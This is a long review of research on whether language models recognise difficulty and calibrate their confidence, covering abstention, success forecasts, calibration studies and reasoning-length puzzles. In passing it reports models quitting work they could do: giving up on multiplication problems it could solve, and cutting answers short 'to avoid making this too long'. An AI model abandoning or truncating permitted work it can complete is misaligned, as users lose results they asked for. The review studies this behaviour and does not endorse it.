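When a model abstains, the prompt may be the reason. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three recent small models 1,000 logic questions from two datasets, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although it was never the right answer. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 62% to 23% on the harder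 dataset.

Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's explanation described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The same change had little effect on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the questions that models had declined, the models answered about 66% correctly. The researchers conclude that the extra option triggers much of the abstention, and that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention as well as expressing real doubt.

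The results are also consistent with the models abstaining for good reason. Their 66% accuracy on the declined questions is what a model would score on true-or-false questions if it could solve a third of them and guessed at random on the rest. When "Unknown" was available, the models were right about 91% of the time on the questions they answered, so they were much less reliable on the ones they declined. They also abstained more often as the required number of proof steps grew. At 66% accuracy, abstaining is the better choice if the penalty for a mistake is at least about twice the reward for a correct answer. The prompt didn't state the penalty, so it didn't establish how confident a model should be before answering. The "Cerulean" replies could likewise come from models that were uncertain and had only that option for expressing it.

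When the models were asked why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of their explanations described the question as objectively unanswerable rather than beyond the model's ability. In formal logic, "Unknown" can mean that the premises don't determine the answer, so many of these abstentions may have been wrong answers. A SAT test that offers "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" and "unknown" would create the same confusion unless the prompt explains that "unknown" means the model can't determine the answer, not that the formula has none.

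Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models have a real internal signal of confidence. They had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option factual questions and used the probability it assigned to its chosen option, after rescaling, as its confidence. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, which let it abstain when no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of general question difficulty or of the question's wording and topic. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

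Kumaran and colleagues intervened in another model, Gemma 3 27B, to test whether confidence affects abstention rather than only predicting it. They calculated the average difference between its activations on questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and questions where it did so weakly. They then added or subtracted this difference, at varying strengths, while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions with no intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

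Something in those activations clearly controls abstention, but it may not be confidence in being right. The researchers defined the direction partly by how strongly the model favored the abstention option, so pushing along it would probably change how often the model abstains even if the direction carried no information about correctness.

GPT-4o also made poor use of its option to abstain. Abstaining raised its accuracy on the questions it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It avoided 229 wrong answers but lost 337 right ones, which improves the overall score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about one and a half times the credit for a right one. Better information was available inside the model, whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions.

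The two studies are compatible if confidence helps determine *which* questions a model declines, while the prompt strongly affects *how many*. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest this. In a further experiment, they told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. The wording that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstentions in Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that produced the most abstentions. GPT-4o followed the instruction but was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

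It is uncertain whether confidence plays the same part with random formulas, since Kumaran and colleagues studied recall. GPT-4o either could recall who had won a given prize or couldn't, and it replied with a single digit. With a formula, a model may have no useful estimate of its chances of solving it until it has searched for a while.

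## Can a model predict its success before it attempts a problem?

Before attempting a random formula, a model can base its prediction on little more than the formula's length and clause density, and perhaps what it has learned about how well it does on such formulas. A prediction made at this point is the strictest test of difficulty awareness, because the model has no partial search to draw on and no assignment to check.

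### Coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues collected such forecasts for 1,140 short Python tasks. They told Llama, GPT and Claude models to give the probability that they would get each task right in a single attempt, without solving it, and warned them that a later failure would be very costly. The models attempted the tasks separately.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they tended to give higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. Among Llama and GPT models, the more capable ones were no better at this. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, but most Claude models ranked them worse than several Llama and GPT models did.

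The second experiment used the contracts described earlier, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model now saw nine in a row and learned the result of every contract it accepted. If a model accepts a share h of the contracts it can fulfil and a share f of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

$$\frac{h-f}{2}$$

Perfect foresight earns 50 cents, and choosing at random earns nothing.

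GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing throughout. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits had risen even though its AUROC had not. Declining contracts at random would not have raised its profits, so its forecasts must have contained useful information from the start, and it had only been accepting contracts too readily. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also raised their profits mainly by accepting fewer contracts. The models' choices were largely consistent with the probabilities they stated, so their bad choices came mostly from overestimating their chances of success. Even after failing half the time, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%.

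The choice of tasks limits how well the profits measure self-knowledge. To give all models the same odds, Barkan and colleagues drew from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed (with small adjustments for two models released later). A model could therefore make money by recognizing what is hard for language models in general. The other 676 tasks, which some models solved and others didn't, would have been a better test of whether a model knows its own strengths.

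### Forecasts during longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 software repairs that required too many steps for a reasoning model to finish in its reasoning before giving a forecast. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls per repair, and gave a new probability of success after each call.

Most models' forecasts did not improve as they learned more about the task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because their confidence increased quickly on repairs that would succeed, then fell below its starting value as their confidence on repairs that would fail caught up. Reasoning models forecast no better than the others.

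Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite drift on 100 harder repairs, where a second copy of the model judged the first copy's work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimated chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, while its true success rate was 27%. The growing doubt was no more useful than the growing confidence had been, because the estimates fell slightly more on the repairs that succeeded. Before any work began, when the judging copy could read the code but not run or change it, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time.

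*Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' forecasts of their own success on an easier and a harder set of computer terminal tasks, with forecasts based on the task description alone. Every model lowered its forecasts on the harder set, but by less than its success rate fell. The large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, while the small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points.

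### How well do forecasts rank problems?

Overconfidence can be corrected from a record of past results, so the ranking matters more. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for forecasts on 1,800 questions in each of three fields. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off*, asked the open model gpt-oss-120b about competition mathematics. These are the AUROCs of forecasts made before an attempt:

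| Model | Task | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repairs | 0.62 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 0.64 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 0.53 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Facts / logic / mathematics | 0.57 / 0.68 / 0.72 | Kale |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts / logic / mathematics | 0.66 / 0.77 / 0.50 | Kale |
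| gpt-oss-120b | Competition mathematics | 0.86 | Yang and colleagues |

The repair figures come from only 100 tasks, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 0.49 to 0.78. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked logic questions fairly well but mathematics questions no better than chance, so a good result in one field is weak evidence of a good result in another.

The figure for gpt-oss-120b stands out, and its forecasts were also well calibrated overall, averaging about 53% when it solved 52% of the problems. But the problems ranged from school contests to olympiads, and a wide spread of difficulty makes ranking easier. The benchmark's own ten-level difficulty label, which uses no model's self-assessment, reached an AUROC of 0.77 on the same problems, so the forecasts should get credit only for the amount by which they exceed 0.77.

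### A multiplication test

Models can also be far too pessimistic. In an informal 2026 test, an independent tester asked Claude Opus 4.5 to state its confidence and then multiply twelve pairs of numbers by hand, of three to fourteen digits each. Its confidence was 92% for the three-digit pair, 15% for six digits and less than 0.5% for eight digits or more. It got four right and gave up on the rest. The tester then required it to attempt every problem by two methods whose results had to match. Claude got all twelve right, though its stated confidence on the six longest was still below 1%.

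This test was very small and covered only one skill. The tester ran each condition four times in an ordinary chat window, discarded the outlier and averaged the other three. GPT and Gemini models were also underconfident on the longest numbers, but they often didn't show their working and may have run code.

The forecasts were quite good for the plain prompt. They added up to about 2.3 expected successes, against four actual ones, and ranked every success above every failure. They were wildly wrong only when a different prompt changed how the model worked on the problems. A forecast, like a success rate, applies only to particular conditions, and a pessimistic one can come true because the model stops working on the problem.

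It is still odd that confidence stayed so low when the instructions became much more demanding. One possible explanation is that models learn about language models from text written mostly about their predecessors, which were bad at long multiplication, so they may underrate abilities that have improved since. The test can't confirm this. Confidence did depend heavily on the wording of the question. For nine-digit numbers, it was 0.1% when the tester asked only for an assessment and 15% to 25% when the model also had to produce the answer.

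Solving satisfiability problems by hand is similarly long and mechanical. The model's answer that a 10-variable formula was "unfeasible" without software may likewise have underestimated what the model could do.

### Difficulty ratings on exam questions

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and college admission exams, then checked whether the models failed the questions they had rated as hard. On average, the ratings predicted the models' own failures only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues call metacognitive blindness. The average AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-5 had the highest at 0.67.

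The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the models could see the correct answer and rated how hard each question was *for students*. What is hard for students is often easy for models. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. The correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was only 0.13 on the medical exam and at most 0.39 on the others. A model that perfectly judged difficulty for students would therefore still have predicted its own mistakes poorly. The result does show that a general rating of difficulty can't replace a forecast, so a tester has to ask the model about its own chances of success.

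### Does the forecast concern the model itself?

A model's forecast of its own success may contain nothing specific to that model, even when phrased in the first person. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates. Predictions based only on a description of the situation barely correlated with the measured rates (0.04 on average). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that older models' ratings of their own skill were comparatively unreliable when based on a task description. A tester should therefore show the model the formula itself and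 not just ask how well it does on 3-SAT with 50 variables.

Blandfort and Pawar then changed only the subject of the question, from "you" to capable AI agents in general. The correlation was 0.28, at least as high as before. The average of what *other* models predicted about themselves gave a higher correlation, 0.35. Averaging removes noise, which slightly favours the other models in that comparison, but individual answers also predicted other models' behaviour almost as well (a correlation of 0.25) as the answering model's own (0.27).

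Most of these evaluations concern conduct, such as bias or lying under pressure. One concerned ability, and there the correlations were 0.43 for "you" and 0.40 for AI agents in general. But Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much a model could have known about itself in particular. If r is the correlation between its measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the share specific to the model is at most about

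$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

For ability this was only about 0.04, because largely the same subjects were hard for all the models. That left so little to predict that even a model with excellent self-knowledge could hardly have shown it. The predictions were also about success rates for whole subjects, which may hide differences between individual problems.

The experiment implies that any test of a model's forecasts needs a control in which other models forecast that model's success on the same problems. The model's own forecasts should be more accurate than theirs.

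Yang and colleagues came close to running this control. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B whether gpt-oss-120b would solve each problem. Their forecasts had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.77, against 0.86 for gpt-oss-120b's own. This gap is the best evidence here for real self-knowledge, but the other two models may simply be worse at judging mathematics problems. gpt-oss-120b also reasons before it replies, and on 72 of 423 problems it reached its length limit before stating a forecast, so some of the forecasts it did state may rest on a partial attempt. When Gemma forecast its own success on a different selection of problems, its AUROC was 0.79, barely above the 0.77 obtained from the difficulty label on those problems.

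A cleaner comparison is to have two models of similar ability predict both their own success and each other's. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B after training both to predict whether an answer would be correct. Without seeing the answers, each model predicted the other's success about as well as its own. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) argues against generalizing from such ties because they can hide real self-knowledge. When two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, one can predict the other just by predicting itself. Comparing them on questions where their results differ avoids this problem.

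Structured formulas could supply such questions. In Verma's experiment, Llama 4 did better on expander formulas than on ladders, while Llama 3.3 did the reverse, so a forecast that fit one model would be wrong for the other.

### Random formulas

No published study appears to have asked models to predict their own success on random SAT or graph colouring instances. Studies of other questions offer a few hints. According to *Fast Analysis of the OpenAI O1-Preview Model in Solving Random K-SAT Problem* (2024), o1-preview seemed to assess a formula's complexity and consider calling a solver before trying the formula itself. Hazra and colleagues noticed that models often proposed passing a formula to a solver, or sketched a method without giving a solution. These sketches became more common as formulas grew, but DeepSeek-R1 attempted every formula. Neither study compared this behaviour with the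 model's chance of success on the same formula.

Reacting to a problem's size would be a modest achievement. Most models succeeded on the low-density 75-variable formulas of Zhang and colleagues and failed on the high-density ones, so a model could have predicted its results almost perfectly by counting clauses. That method would have an AUROC of 0.5 on formulas that all had the same numbers of variables and clauses.

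## Does confidence in a finished answer fall as problems get harder?

Once a model has an answer, it can base its confidence on more than the problem's length and clause density. It can easily check a satisfying assignment, however hard the formula was to solve. It has no such simple check for "unsatisfiable", so its confidence in that answer should fall as the search becomes too long to finish. Average confidence should therefore drop on harder formulas, but only because more of the answers are wrong or unsupported.

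### The hard-easy effect

People's confidence usually falls on harder questions, but less than their accuracy does, so they are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

The effect doesn't require vanity, or even bad calibration. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy formulas and 10% of hard ones, sees equal numbers of each, and can tell which kind it has in front of it three times out of four. Of the formulas that look easy to it, it will solve

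$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and of those that look hard, 30%. If it states exactly these figures, its calibration is perfect. Yet its average confidence on the truly hard formulas is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70% = 40%, four times its success rate there, while on the truly easy ones it is 60%, far below 90%. A hard-easy effect can thus come entirely from poor discrimination.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) favour an explanation of this kind in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. To vary difficulty while holding everything else fixed, they built a set called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10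 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official life tables. With a 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the real probability was 10%. With a 20-year margin, they were underconfident, averaging 81% when the real probability was 92%.

Michael and colleagues then regressed overconfidence on difficulty, which they defined as one minus the best achievable chance of success. Since most models guessed nearly as well as possible, a slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means confidence stays the same. The slope averaged 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05.

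LifeEval is a lenient test, though. The question states the margin, so a model can estimate the difficulty without attempting an answer, and the uncertainty comes from the world rather than from the model's skill. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also used specific values from the life tables in about 71% of their replies, so they may have memorized the probabilities.

Logic games from the American law school entrance exam are much closer to constraint problems. One asks for a schedule in which six of eight students give reports over three days, subject to rules about who can speak when. These are the results for five of the models on the logic games and on a set of reading questions:

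| Model | Logic games: accuracy | Logic games: confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |

GPT-4o and Llama were more confident on the logic games than on the reading questions, even though their accuracy was more than 50 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence did fall, but only by 11 points, while its accuracy fell by 53. Confidence was also a poor guide to which model was more accurate, since o3 was right nearly every time but reported less confidence than GPT-4o, which got almost two thirds of the games wrong.

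The prompt limited written reasoning to 100 words, a severe handicap for a model that cannot reason privately first. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4, classed as a reasoning model, scored more like the chat models. Michael and colleagues also kept only the questions to which all 11 models gave a readable reply, which left 86 of the 230 logic games. If models ran out of room on the hardest games, this filter would have removed those games.

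### Looking back at a puzzle

Self-assessment should be easier once a model has finished its answer. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested this by asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they attempted a problem and again when they could see their own answer. The problems included 400 logic puzzles involving deduction, constraints and spatial reasoning.

| Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
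|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

In mathematics, Claude's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones before it answered, but did so fairly well afterward. On the logic puzzles, answering first did not improve this ability, and Claude's calibration got worse. GPT-5.4's calibration improved on the puzzles, but its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones hardly did. The Brier scores after answering were 0.31 for GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for Claude. Always saying "50%" scores 0.25, so both models would have done better by giving that answer every time.

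This is odd if puzzle solutions are easy to check, but Kale's prompt may have discouraged the models from checking by telling them to reflect on their confidence and not to solve the problem again.

Older models could also make mistakes when checking answers. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4 to verify 500 proposed graph colourings, some of them correct. GPT-4's typical mistake was to reject a colouring by claiming that an edge joined two points of the same colour when none did. A model that makes this mistake would have low confidence in some correct answers.

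Some newer models assess an answer well when they have the material to check it. In another of their test sets, Michael and colleagues showed models a short passage, a question and an answer, and told them that the answer was their own. About half of the answers were false. o3's confidence averaged 54%, with a calibration error of 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%.

### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

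A model's behaviour may indicate its confidence even when the percentages it states are a poor guide to it. Bao and colleagues compared several behavioural signals on two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC.

The first signal is instability under rewording. The model answers seven versions of a problem, and its instability is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that disagree. On the competition problem described earlier, Qwen3-8B gave one answer twice, another three times, and no usable answer to the other two versions. Only 1 + 3 = 4 pairs match, so its instability is 17/21, or 0.81.

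Semantic entropy uses seven attempts at the *unchanged* problem. One groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as one, and computes

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Seven identical answers give 0, and a split of four against three gives 0.68.

Token entropy is calculated by applying the same formula to the model's probabilities for its next word fragment, then averaging over the whole reply. The value at a given point is high when the model splits its probability between "so" and "thus", just as it is when the split is between two answers.

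Bao and colleagues also asked the models directly for a difficulty rating from 1 to 5, a percentage chance of success, and a phrase such as "somewhat sure". The table gives the rank correlation of each signal with population difficulty, which is the share of the other models that failed the problem. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings match perfectly.

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
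| Instability under rewording | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Self-rated difficulty | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Stated chance of success | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Confidence in words | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Models' behavior was more informative than their self-reports, though not every signal covers the same models. The self-reports were also at a slight disadvantage because they were forecasts, requested without a solution, while the first two signals draw on seven complete attempts. The difficulty rating was about "a strong AI model" rather than the model giving the rating, which may be why it matched other models' failures better than first-person confidence did.

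All these correlations are with other models' failures, so they don't measure difficulty awareness directly. That may matter less than it seems if *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) is right that a model's difficulty estimate is about as informative about another model's performance as about its own. A more serious limitation is that the signals separate easy problems from moderately hard ones much better than they separate hard problems from hopeless ones. On problems the model got right, the correlation was 0.49 for instability and 0.44 for semantic entropy, but on problems it got wrong, these fell to 0.18 and 0.14.

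The two best signals would both need changes to work on random formulas. If the task is to find a satisfying assignment, a loosely constrained formula may have hundreds, and a model that solves it seven times may return seven different valid ones. It would then get the highest possible instability on a formula it finds easy. Near the threshold, where solutions are fewer, its correct answers would agree more often. If the task is to give a verdict, a model that answers "satisfiable" to every formula would get the lowest possible instability, however hard the formulas are.

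### Claiming to have found every solution

The nearest evidence on constraint problems comes from a test that asks for all the solutions instead of one. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, generated timetabling problems, in which courses need times and rooms without clashes, and subset-sum problems such as this one: which subsets of {8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45, 48} add up to 62? There are five:

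- 14 + 48
- 22 + 40
- 8 + 14 + 40
- 8 + 16 + 38
- 8 + 14 + 18 + 22

A program found every solution to each problem, so the researchers could measure precision (the share of a model's solutions that are correct) and recall (the share of all correct solutions that the model found). A model that lists only the first two of five correct subsets has 100% precision and 40% recall.

A list of solutions to a SAT formula is complete exactly when adding a clause to forbid each listed solution makes the formula unsatisfiable. So a model that stops early and answers that no solutions remain makes the same mistake as one that gives up a search and answers "unsatisfiable".

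Guan, Chen and colleagues report that models are often overconfident in answers that miss many of the valid solutions. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same three developers, and asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had answered. On timetabling problems, every ordinary model's confidence exceeded its recall, the share of valid solutions it found, by more than 78 points. The gap was smaller for reasoning models, in single digits for OpenAI's o4-mini but above 56 points for the open models. Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence. Adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a first answer led ordinary models to find more of them.

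Part of the gap may come from the question, which asked for confidence "in the proposed answer". A model could take that to mean confidence in the solutions it had listed. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B found 21% of the solutions to the subset-sum problems, but 86% of those it listed were correct. Its calibration error against recall was 68 points, which puts its average confidence near 90% if it was overconfident throughout. That is far too high as an estimate of how complete its lists were, but nearly right for the correctness of the subsets it listed. On timetabling, the same calculation gives a confidence of about 87%, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 10%, so the model was overconfident on either reading.

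Recall is also a poor match for the probability that a list is complete. A model that finds nine of ten solutions and detects that one is missing should report a 0% chance that its list is complete, but this scoring would compare that with its 90% recall and record an error of 90 points.

It is difficult to tell from this test whether confidence fell on harder problems. Guan, Chen and colleagues found that it fell for reasoning models but not for ordinary ones. However, they measured difficulty by the number of solutions, and they treat fewer solutions as harder in one place but seem to treat more as harder in another. Both make sense, because having fewer solutions makes it harder to find one but easier to list them all.

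### The dispute over reasoning models

Reasoning models came out better in most of these comparisons, but researchers disagree about whether they really judge their answers well. Three studies have addressed the question at length:

- Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on trivia and multiple-choice exam questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.
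- Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found the same for mathematics, science and logic puzzles, but not for obscure facts, where small reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones and almost stopped saying "I don't know".
- Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, concluded that reasoning models are typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% when they are wrong, and that deeper reasoning can make this worse.

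The papers' findings conflict less than their titles do, since a model can be less overconfident than its predecessor and still be overconfident. Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so their results can't show whether ordinary models would have done worse.

When an overconfident model gets more answers right, its expected calibration error (ECE) shrinks even if its confidence stays the same. On the logic puzzles that Zeng and colleagues used, DeepSeek-V3 was right 50% of the time with an ECE of 0.39, which implies an average confidence of about 89% if it was overconfident throughout. DeepSeek-R1 was right 89% of the time, with an ECE of 0.08. A model with 89% confidence in every answer would have improved its ECE just as much by solving more puzzles. The rise in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.91 is better evidence that R1's confidence tracks correctness more closely, since constant confidence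 would have left AUROC at 0.5.

The same arithmetic explains much of what Mei and colleagues observed. Calibration error rose as accuracy fell across datasets, with correlations ranging from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for a Gemini model. Roughly constant, high confidence produces this pattern, which is the hard-easy effect again. They did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether confidence still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones within a dataset.

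Yoon and colleagues avoided the problem on trivia, where reasoning hardly changes accuracy. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's output was right 73% of the time and the ordinary version 72%, but ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.04. AUROC rose only from 0.77 to 0.78, so in this pair the gain was mostly in the scale of the numbers rather than in knowing which answers were wrong. (The count of 33 out of 36 needs some caution. The scores printed for two of the six reasoning models are identical to the third decimal on every dataset, which looks like a copying error.)

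Mei and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps the same model by varying the reasoning budgets of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On graduate-level science questions, going from a low to a high budget raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. On obscure facts, which reasoning cannot supply, accuracy barely moved and calibration error grew. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, also examines questions that the models got wrong at every budget. On those questions, more reasoning raised calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since accuracy there is zero, calibration error equals average confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

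Either result could hold for random formulas. Unlike a forgotten date, a formula's answer can be found with more work, and this favours the science result. But beyond the competence boundary, extra work mostly doesn't find the answer, and a long failed search might lead a model to conclude that no solution exists.

How a model is asked for its confidence also makes a large difference. Yoon and colleagues told models to reason about their confidence and then pick one of ten ranges, while Zeng and colleagues mainly asked for a percentage alongside the answer. When Zeng and colleagues asked for it in a second turn instead, Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on competition mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.29, but R1's ECE on obscure facts rose from 0.32 to 0.55. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cites a finding that three round numbers account for more than 78% of replies on a scale from 0 to 100. A model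 that uses only three values can't express small differences in difficulty, even if it detects them.

### Confidence on SAT and colouring

No published study appears to have recorded models' stated confidence in their answers to random SAT or graph colouring problems across different sizes and densities. Zhang and colleagues scored verdicts, and Heyman and Zylberberg counted wrong answers. On graphs with 8 points and four colours, the ordinary models' accuracy typically started near 100% when there were few edges and fell below 30% at the worst edge count. Asking the models how confident they were in each colouring answer would have shown whether their confidence fell too.

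The logic puzzles and logic games are the best substitute for random formulas, and on those the confidence of ordinary models fell far too little as problems got harder, or even rose. That result may not carry over to random formulas, because the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) calls the findings on calibration mixed and task-dependent. Nobody knows whether confidence dips near the threshold, where a solver's work peaks, and recovers beyond it, or just declines as formulas get longer. No one has compared a model's confidence in a satisfying assignment with its confidence in an answer of "unsatisfiable" either.

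Pairs of problems matched in size, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, would give the clearest comparison. If a model answered "satisfiable" to both but was less confident about the unsatisfiable one, size could not explain the difference in confidence.

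## Do reasoning length and internal activations reveal difficulty?

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how one asks for it. Two other signals can be measured without asking the model how confident it is. One is the length of its reasoning, which anyone can measure in tokens if the provider reports it. The other is its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, which researchers can record for models they run themselves. Either signal could indicate that a model recognizes difficulty even if it never says "I don't know".

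### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

Models generally reason longer on harder problems, but only up to a point. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

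As the puzzles grew, the models used more reasoning tokens and became less accurate. Accuracy collapsed to almost zero at a size that differed between models, and near that size their reasoning started to get shorter. Most replies stayed well below the token limit (64,000 for the Claude and DeepSeek models), so the limit didn't cause the shortening. Reasoning length dropped most in OpenAI's o3-mini and least in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

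Shojaee and colleagues interpret the drop as a limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning. It could also mean that the models recognized a problem they couldn't solve and cut their reasoning short, which would be a useful form of difficulty awareness. Before drawing either conclusion, one has to rule out flaws in the experiment.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raises several objections. The first concerns output length. At about 10 tokens per move, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, and 13 disks take 82,000, which exceeds the output limit. However, most models failed before 9 disks, and 8 disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models cut their answers short on purpose. In one replication posted on social media, a model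 wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well in a small number of trials. This shows that they could write down the method, but the program is a textbook exercise, so it doesn't show that they could carry out the method by hand. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that including the method in the prompt didn't improve accuracy, which still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

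The third flaw is more serious. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted every reply to them as a failure. A model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored the same as one that made an illegal move. Still, this can't explain the whole collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

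### Recognition or failure?

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep answers short, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. This rules out the output limit as the main cause, but small errors may still accumulate, because one wrong move spoils the solution. A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right would write 310 tokens (5 disks) without a mistake about 73% of the time, but 2,550 tokens (8 disks) only about 8%.

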